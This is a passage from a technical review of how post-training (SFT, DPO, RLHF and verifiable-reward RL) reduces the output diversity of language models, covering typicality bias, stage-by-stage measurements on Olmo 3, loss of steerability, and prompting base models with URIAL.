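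They also give a version for several options, which assumes that a generalised Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices. In one of their examples, a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, 55 per cent of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and job training, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the formula gives the minimum wage a probability of more than 99.99 per cent, so a user would almost never see the answers chosen by the other 45 per cent.

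Amplifying the majority's choice is useful when labellers disagree because some of them made mistakes, since it removes errors as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that labellers disagreed on about 37 per cent of comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, and that much of this may be random noise. But a 60/40 split produces the same reward gap whether the 40 per cent misread the question, hold different values or had no strong preference between two synonyms, so training on that gap treats all three cases alike.

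Amplification can also make a model worse at problems that have a right answer. In another example from Slocum and colleagues, 60 per cent of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40 per cent use coordinates, but one hard problem requires coordinates. A model that kept the 60/40 split would have a more than 99 per cent chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. After amplification to 98/2, the chance would fall to about 16 per cent.

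The theory also predicts overconfidence, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer does so even when that answer is wrong. Slocum and colleagues found evidence of this after applying DPO to a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. The probabilities the model gave to answers in two multiple-choice tests became a worse guide to whether those answers were correct.

### The advantage of familiar text

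When answers earn equal reward, the reference model's most likely answer keeps its lead without extending it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice the lead grows because labellers prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

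They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = true quality + α log π₀(y|x).

A base model's probability for a text serves here as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the weight that labellers give to typicality. (The full version has a further term that depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Substituting this reward into the formula for the target makes π*(y|x) proportional to

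π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β).

The ratio between the probabilities of two equally good responses stays the same as in the reference model if α is zero, but if α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1 and the ratio grows in favour of the likelier response. When α equals β, for example, a response that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes four times as likely. This bias matters most when a request has many good answers, as with requests for jokes or stories.

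To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured each response's likelihood under two large base models and used it in a Bradley-Terry model to predict which response people rated more helpful. They estimated α, the strength of the bias, at about 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

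This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so, because the pairs had equal ratings only for correctness. Clear, complete and grammatical writing may be both more helpful and more predictable, in which case part of α measures real quality.

The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, their value of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.0057, which gives an exponent of only about 1.06 when β is 0.1. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7 and make an answer twice as likely as its rival about 100 times as likely, but this larger exponent is only an illustration.

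The effect could still be large. Odds 42 per cent higher correspond to a reward gap of about 0.35. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the typical response's relative probability by about 33.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred response was the more likely one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. They did not match these pairs for correctness, so some of the excess over 50 per cent may reflect better answers.

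One of the four datasets had labels from GPT-4, and AI judges seem to have a similar bias. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues found that a judge's apparent preference for its own writing is a preference for text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Replacing human labellers with AI judges is therefore unlikely to remove typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

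### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) appear to prove the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write plausible but incorrect reasoning steps and another to detect them, and they want the first to keep producing different errors. Their proof uses the same formula for the optimum. An exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every response some probability, the target does too. They conclude that the model cannot collapse onto one response or a small set of them.

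The proof is correct, but it shows only that no response has a probability of exactly zero. In the 80/20 example, the target gives the minority's answer a probability of about one in a million. A user would have to ask the same question roughly 700,000 times to have a 50% chance of seeing it, and still about 40 times in the 60/40 example.

Nearly every language model passes this test, even a badly collapsed one, because the last step of its calculation gives every possible token a positive probability. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as the weight of the penalty approaches zero, and they set that weight to 0.01 in their experiments. Their result is still useful in practice, because a different prompt or sampling method could recover a response that has a small probability.

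### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the result of perfect training, and developers usually stop well before that, so the actual loss of variety is often smaller than these examples suggest. It can still be large because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically. With β at 0.1, going from ten equally likely answers to one of them adds a penalty of only 0.23.

Training can also narrow a model's output more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave it the same reward for either number, as long as it used the right format. With equal rewards, the formula predicts that the model will keep its original ratio between the two numbers. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one number. Most of these runs settled on 1, which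 the original model favoured, but some settled on 2.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation based on how models learn. It analyses a simplified learner that has one adjustable score per answer and no KL penalty. An answer's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the score of the more probable one therefore grows faster. Small chance differences early in training can determine which answer becomes more probable.

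Suppose such a learner starts with 30 per cent on one correct answer, 20 per cent on another and 50 per cent on a wrong one. By the time 99 per cent of its answers are correct, the equation puts the two correct answers at about 82 and 17 per cent, whereas keeping their original ratio would put them at about 59 and 40. The drift then slows, because the reward for a correct answer is barely above the average once errors are rare. At 99.9 per cent correct, the less common correct answer still has about 7 per cent. The paper's conclusion that collapse is inevitable therefore applies to the very long run. A KL penalty, which the equation omits, would oppose the drift.

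The narrowing is milder on more realistic tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on users' requests, using scores from a reward model, and then sampled ten responses to each open-ended test prompt. With ordinary GRPO, the average number of distinct responses per prompt went from 4.01 before training to 3.96 after, a difference well within the margin of error. Responses became somewhat more alike in meaning, but their word sequences became more varied. Since the model was already a chat model, earlier training may have removed much of the variety before the experiment began.

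The formula applies to complete responses, but readers mostly notice ideas. The probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, and when β is small the highest-scoring wordings make up most of that sum. Suppose a reference model uses the river and the thief equally often as metaphors for time. Every wording of the river scores 1, while nine-tenths of the wordings of the thief score 0.9 and the rest score 1.2. The river has the higher average score, but with β at 0.05 the thief is more than five times as probable as the river under the target, with nearly all of its probability on the wordings that score 1.2. An idea can therefore displace others because labellers like one way of wording it.

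Finally, the formula takes the reference model as given, and in most recipes that model has already been through SFT. Zhang and colleagues note that SFT and rigid chat templates can also limit variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If SFT has made such a pattern common, reward training preserves its lead over other stories that earn the same reward, and typicality bias may widen that lead. To separate the effects of SFT and reward training, researchers have to measure the same model before and after each stage.

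## How much diversity post-training removes, and at which stage

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the blog post that popularised the term for language models. It compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 nearly always answered that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99 per cent. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

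People usually get more varied output by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they quickly turned into nonsense. janus also rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue, but it usually returned to almost the same closing sentence. Some prompts did produce varied output. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 produced numbers that were close to uniformly distributed.

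In the post's original title, janus blamed the collapse on RLHF. Eleven days later janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to OpenAI documentation, the company had used SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT could have copied a collapse that RLHF caused.

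*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The model did not collapse onto 97, and across four prompts the base model's next token was not consistently harder to predict than those of the SFT and RLHF models. One commenter objected that the predictability of single tokens was the wrong thing to measure. Stories could differ in wording and still be essentially the same, as in an anecdote janus had passed on from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment, so that every story ended at a wedding party.

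Outside researchers could not use OpenAI's models to determine how much diversity each stage of post-training removes, because they did not know what data each model had been trained on. They needed a model family with public training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. They also needed a diversity metric that measures differences in meaning.

### Olmo 3 at each stage

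Olmo 3 provides both the data and the checkpoints. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, all descended from one base model. Three are from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three are from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Six more are from the RL-Zero branch, which skips SFT and DPO.

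The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, which covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, following instructions, story writing and contested questions of value. For their main measure, they converted each response into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs. They also measured the variety of word sequences, how often responses contradicted one another, and the effective number of different responses. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning first, so the figures describe only the final answers.

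The table shows how much diversity of meaning changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full recipes ended with almost the same diversity but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. This second round of SFT recovered a median of 40 per cent of the diversity that the first had removed, so SFT can also increase diversity.

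The explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed. The two lines also differ in starting point and in whether the model reasons before it answers. Karouzos and colleagues did test the effect of the reasoning, by inserting an empty reasoning block so that the Think models skipped it. Diversity stayed about the same, apart from small increases on stories and on one instruction test, while accuracy on the six tasks with checkable answers fell by 8 to 32 per cent. The narrowing therefore came from what the models had learned, not from the format of their answers.

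Word-level measures would have missed the loss of diversity. On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all tasks, 16 samples from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct responses, while 16 from either finished model amounted to about 1.8. The Think line lost the most diversity on a set of contested topics (78 per cent) and on questions about common misconceptions (79 per cent).

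These percentages depend on the sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At 1.0, the base model's outputs would probably have been more varied, and the measured losses of diversity larger.

### Removing errors and removing ideas

Diversity is of little use if most of the varied answers are bad. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The judge may have favoured the Instruct line because related OpenAI models generated part of that line's training data. But bias alone is unlikely to explain so wide a margin. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories and won only about half of its comparisons.

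RL-Zero's 93 per cent is less impressive for the same reason. On a school mathematics test, its variants solved 50 to 61 per cent of problems, against 56 per cent for the base model, 80 per cent for Instruct and 93 per cent for Think. The training hardly changed either the model's accuracy or the variety of its outputs on that task. The result shows that reinforcement learning does not always destroy diversity, but not that a developer could use this approach to match the full recipe's quality while keeping the variety.

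On the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated diversity lost by removing errors from real narrowing among correct answers. They measured diversity among all 16 responses and again among only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, diversity among the correct responses would stay the same. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the decline remained when only correct responses were counted, so most of it was real narrowing. The share was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one programming test and less than 10 per cent on another.

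Losing correct alternatives reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and returning the most frequent one. Voting helps only if the samples differ. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's score on school mathematics by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, mostly because the Think model already scored 93 per cent. An algebra test allows a fairer comparison, since an RL-Zero model and a Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49 per cent before voting. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

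Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, used a measure of diversity that also accounts for quality. They rewrote 108 competitive programming problems so that the prompt specified only the input, and the model could write any program that used it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all of those inputs, even if their code looked different. In its simplest version, the measure, called effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled.

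Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had higher effective diversity than SFT or base models because they wrote many more valid programs, even though those programs were less varied among themselves. For example, suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which four run and all four do different things. Its effective diversity is 4/16, or 25 per cent. If a tuned model also writes 16 programs, and 14 run but do only seven different things, it scores 7/16, or 44 per cent.

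They also report higher effective diversity for preference-tuned models on 100 story prompts. An AI judge scored the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, so this result, unlike the programming result, depends on how the judge rates quality.

Effective diversity is a useful measure for someone who samples many outputs and discards the failures. It is less useful for questions of opinion, because a base model's rambling answer may express a different view from a tuned model's fluent one, but the measure gives the rambling answer little weight. The result also depends on the baseline, since a base model prompted well enough to be coherent would produce more valid outputs and might keep more of its variety.

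### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks are judged by how varied the outputs are. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions: the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3, whose last training stage uses verifiable rewards, and Meta's own instruction-tuned model.

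When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, every post-trained model gave 7 most often, and Meta's model gave it most of the time. The base model's answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was still the most common, so in this case post-training amplified an existing bias. The numbers text-davinci-002 gave most often, by contrast, seemed unrelated to the base model's. In sequences of ten such integers, the base model most often produced three repeats, as a truly random process does, while every post-trained model most often produced none.

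In rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek, the models played an opponent that could read their probabilities and always countered the most likely move, so more predictable models would lose more often. The score was the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock paper scissors and about 71 in hide-and-seek, because it could choose among several hiding places.

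At 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 51 in hide-and-seek. The Tülu model scored 6 after SFT, −30 after DPO and −34 after the final stage, reinforcement learning. In rock paper scissors, the corresponding scores were −15, −21, −34 and −34. SFT and DPO both made the model easier to predict, while reinforcement learning lowered the score by at most about 5 points in either game at either size. Similarly, in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, DPO removed much of the diversity that SFT had left.

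West and Potts also held poetry contests on four topics. Each contest had 15 four-line poems, five from the base model and five from each of two post-trained models, all with 70 billion parameters. People compared the poems in pairs, with separate sets of comparisons for originality, pleasantness and preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, although its poems had the worst typical rank for preference, between tenth and eleventh out of 15.

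Across the 60 poems, readers' preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. If labellers in preference training judge the same way, they reward pleasantness but not originality. The experiment is small, but the judges were human, and like the AI judge of the Olmo stories, they mostly preferred the post-trained writing.

### Losing access to the opposing view

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it by asking. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training a model towards one point of view also makes it harder to steer towards others.

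The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that express opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested checkpoints saved during training. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They left all questions about work and family out of the training data to check whether the effects spread to new topics.

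In the default test, the prompt contained only the question. In the steering test, it also described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both ends.

Early in the first epoch of SFT, models already chose the trained view by default on nearly all held-out questions. Steerability started high and declined more gradually, including on topics left out of training. RLHF and DPO also shifted the default and reduced steerability, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. When models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, steerability lasted longer but eventually fell too.

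When a model fails to express a requested view, it might be unable to identify which answer fits that view, or it might identify the right answer and still give the other one. Dierking and colleagues separated these cases by giving the model a description of one view and asking which of the two options expressed it. Performance on this recognition test fell at a similar rate to steerability, and recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed.

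The researchers then took the Llama models with the most training, which had scored near zero on both tests, and fine-tuned them on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, both scores exceeded 90 per cent on held-out questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may be transfer between near-identical tasks, because the two tests are worded similarly.

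This fast recovery suggests that training had suppressed the knowledge of the opposing view without erasing it. Scores near zero also suggest this, because a model that guessed at random would sometimes match both descriptions correctly. A model scoring near zero kept choosing the trained answer whichever view the prompt described. Some models could also still argue for the opposing option in their own words, even though they could no longer pick it.

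These experiments deliberately used an extreme training signal. Every example favoured the same side, except in some RLHF runs with added disagreement, whereas commercial training mixes many goals and usually includes training to follow instructions. The experiments therefore show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but they don't measure how much steerability a typical assistant has lost.

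### Different models, similar answers

These experiments each follow one model at a time, but Jiang and colleagues also found similarities between the answers of different models, including some identical wording. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. The researchers also pooled 1,250 responses to each request, 50 from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar responses came from about eight different models on average.

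That number is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it would be 1 if each model's responses were completely different from the others', and about 22 if responses didn't depend on which model wrote them. They also re-examined the best-known example from the original study, in which metaphors for time appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues supplied, 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving.

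People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts for comparison, but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues compared finished models, so their results cannot show which stage of training made the models alike. They leave the cause open but mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes. If many developers fine-tune on text from the same few teacher models, SFT would make each model's output less varied and the models more similar to one another.

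Reward models could also contribute to the loss of diversity. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. Agreement was weaker among responses that people rated about equally. Part of this drop is statistical, since correlations shrink when the items differ less. But if a reward model ranks equally good answers more or less arbitrarily, optimisation can still favour some of them over others.

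### Models that vary more than people

A model's responses can be too varied as well as too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For a question with a fixed list of answers, this is the sum of the squared probabilities. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three answers, their collision probability is 0.38. A model that splits 80, 15 and 5 per cent has a collision probability of 0.665. The ratio of the model's figure to the human one is 1.75, and any ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than the people.

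One study tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys, using prompts that described a demographic group. A ratio above 1 means that a model's responses varied less than people's. Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were clearly too uniform, while the fourth started close to the human level. On programming problems, the ratios compared the structure of the code and ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did.

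The programming comparison may overstate how much more varied the models' output is than people's. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of their extra variety may come from mistakes.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the human answers. After about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. The ratios on the programming problems also moved towards 1, some from above and others from below. But small amounts of data could reduce diversity. The model that started closest to the human level became much too uniform early in fine-tuning, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, before it recovered.

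Their theory explains why enough data should work. If p is the distribution of human responses and q is the model's, the two collision probabilities cannot differ by more than

√KL(p ‖ q).

SFT reduces this divergence when its examples come from p, so a model that has learned the human distribution well must also have roughly the right amount of variety. But a model could match people's level of agreement and still concentrate on different answers than people do.

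### Where the reward objective fits

In Olmo 3's Think line, SFT accounts for the entire net loss of diversity. The closed-form optimum for RLHF and DPO cannot explain this loss directly, because it takes the model after SFT as given. An optimal SFT model reproduces the distribution of its training examples. Examples from two teachers are narrow, and if each question has one fixed answer, as in the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, the optimal model gives that answer every time. SFT can also restore variety when the training data contains thousands of answers from different people.

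Rewards may still cause some of the diversity loss at the SFT stage, because a student model that imitates a teacher with reduced diversity also loses diversity. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, one of the Think line's two teachers, with reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-002 learned partly from the output of other trained models. Measuring how much of the Think line's loss arose this way would require repeating its SFT stage with human-written answers to the same prompts.

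The theory fits the DPO stage better. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that the Instruct line still had, and it made the Tülu models markedly easier to beat at both games. Dierking and colleagues found that a weaker KL penalty reduces steerability further, as one would expect if the penalty limits the amplification of one view. The Think line lost only 4 of its remaining 38 points to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's responses are nearly all alike, the chosen and rejected ones give it little to learn from.

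Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had the smallest average effect in both full recipes, and theory does not predict a large one. Olmo 3's version rewarded correct answers equally and had no KL penalty, so any mixture of correct answers was equally good under its objective, and the outcome depends on how learning proceeds. On school mathematics, however, this stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line, which is consistent with the tendency of the more common correct answer to gain probability faster.

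Broader SFT data did not make the final model more diverse. Before DPO, the Instruct line had 62 per cent of the base model's diversity, compared with 38 per cent for the Think line, but it finished with slightly less than the Think line.

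## Aligning a base model with a prompt or a few examples

Both of Olmo 3's full recipes removed about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. To avoid that loss, a developer could skip most of post-training and use a prompt or a small amount of SFT to get the behaviour they want from the base model. Whether this works depends on how much of an assistant's ability the base model already has.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

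*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with users. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

To test it, they applied SFT to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 1,000 examples and no reward model. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 items from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts and rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard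 and 65 per cent with OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. LIMA also usually did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and most of the prompts were open-ended requests, where style matters a lot. Human preferences also influenced the result, even without a reward model. The researchers included Stack Exchange answers only if reader votes had given them a score of at least 10, and they chose the final checkpoint by reading answers to 50 further prompts.

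Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They generated answers to 1,000 requests with Llama 2's chat model, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and partial answer, and checked where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. It ranked first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 per cent. Most of the larger disagreements involved stylistic and safety-related words, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", and they became rarer as the answer went on. Results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the tuned model had been trained only with SFT.

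This shows that tuning changes few token choices, but a few tokens can change a whole answer. In a 200-token response, 7.8 per cent is about 16 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the answer begins with a refusal. The comparison also gave the base model the chat model's partial answer at every step. Once an answer has opened with an apology, almost any competent model can predict the rest, so high agreement late in a response doesn't show that the base model would have written that response on its own.

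### How a URIAL prompt works

If tuning mainly changes how an answer begins and is laid out, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues designed such a prompt, URIAL ("untuned LLMs with restyled in-context alignment"). A base model that is given only a question may repeat it, add more questions or continue with background text, since all of these follow questions in ordinary documents. URIAL puts the question at the end of a document in which an assistant has answered several others, so the most likely continuation is another answer of the same kind.

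The document opens by introducing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. It then gives rules adapted from Llama 2's system prompt: the assistant is helpful, respectful and honest, gives well-structured and detailed answers, avoids harmful or false content, and may decline controversial topics. In effect, this gives the base model a persona to write as.

Three fixed examples come next. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, declines and suggests going to the authorities. In the second, a detective asks how to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the assistant lists lawful techniques. In the third, a user asks for common types of renewable energy, and the assistant greets the user and explains each type in a numbered list. The examples show the model how to open an answer, how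 much detail to give and when to refuse, but provide almost no information about the next user's question.

Lin and colleagues scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, using GPT-4 as the judge for 800 ordinary requests and ChatGPT for 200 harmful ones. With a bare template, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 2.90. URIAL raised this to 4.33, slightly below the 4.47 of Llama 2's chat model. Stronger base models with URIAL outscored their tuned versions. Mistral 7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its SFT version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF.

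A model prompted with URIAL needs no reward training, but the style of the prompt's examples comes from models that had it. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer in lists, attributed this to their reward models, and wrote the examples in the same style. The prompt therefore passes on some of what OpenAI's labellers preferred. OpenAI models also scored the results.

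### Later tests of prompting

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table compares base models prompted with URIAL with their developers' tuned versions.

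| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, first answer | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the tuned versions on first answers only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, two of the models in the original study. The tuned Llama 3 70B was much better than the tuned Llama 2 70B, but the base model prompted with URIAL hardly improved on first answers between the two generations and got worse on follow-ups. URIAL therefore matched the tuned Llama 2 70B partly because post-training was weaker in 2023.

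The follow-up scores were low partly because all three examples are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two exchanges, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more single exchanges raised the first-answer score until it levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, but it lowered the follow-up score, eventually to below that of the base model with no examples.

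Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the one that gave the best score, then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. Because the search also used MT-Bench to choose the examples, some of that gain may not carry over to other requests. The improvement was smaller and less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.

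They also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Removing the list of rules made no clear difference to the scores. Removing the questions and leaving only the three answers barely lowered Mistral 7B v0.2's score, from 6.99 to 6.94. But the score fell to 5.04 when they paired each answer with the wrong question, and to 4.13 when they used answers from a different kind of task. These results fit the view that the examples mostly convey a style, as long as the style suits the question.

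URIAL's scores also depended, less visibly, on the sampling method. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always gave its most likely token, and penalised repeated words. With the same settings and no examples, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At a temperature of 1 with no restriction on unlikely tokens, the prompted base model did clearly worse, while the tuned model performed about equally well at every setting. This weakens the case for prompting as a way to keep diversity, because a base model's variety appears when tokens are sampled from its full distribution, and URIAL's scores came from always taking the most likely token.

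Prompting can still be the better choice for a developer with very little data. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the same high-quality examples either in the prompt or as SFT data. On Mistral, the two methods had almost the same first-answer scores with up to 50 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. SFT was better on follow-up questions throughout, even though its training examples were also single exchanges.

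### Skills that keep improving with more data

The evidence for LIMA and URIAL comes mostly from judges who compare or rate whole answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) also used tasks with checkable answers, and the two kinds of measurement gave very different results. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. But GPT-4o, comparing their answers to these problems under LIMA's own instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24 per cent, because it rewarded friendly, well-presented answers even when they were wrong.

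Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT data, up to about 10,000 examples on most tasks, for models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning, performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b is 5, for example, ten times as much data multiplies the score by about 1.6. The law can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 per cent, but it held over the range they tested, with no sign of the early plateau that the hypothesis might lead one to expect.

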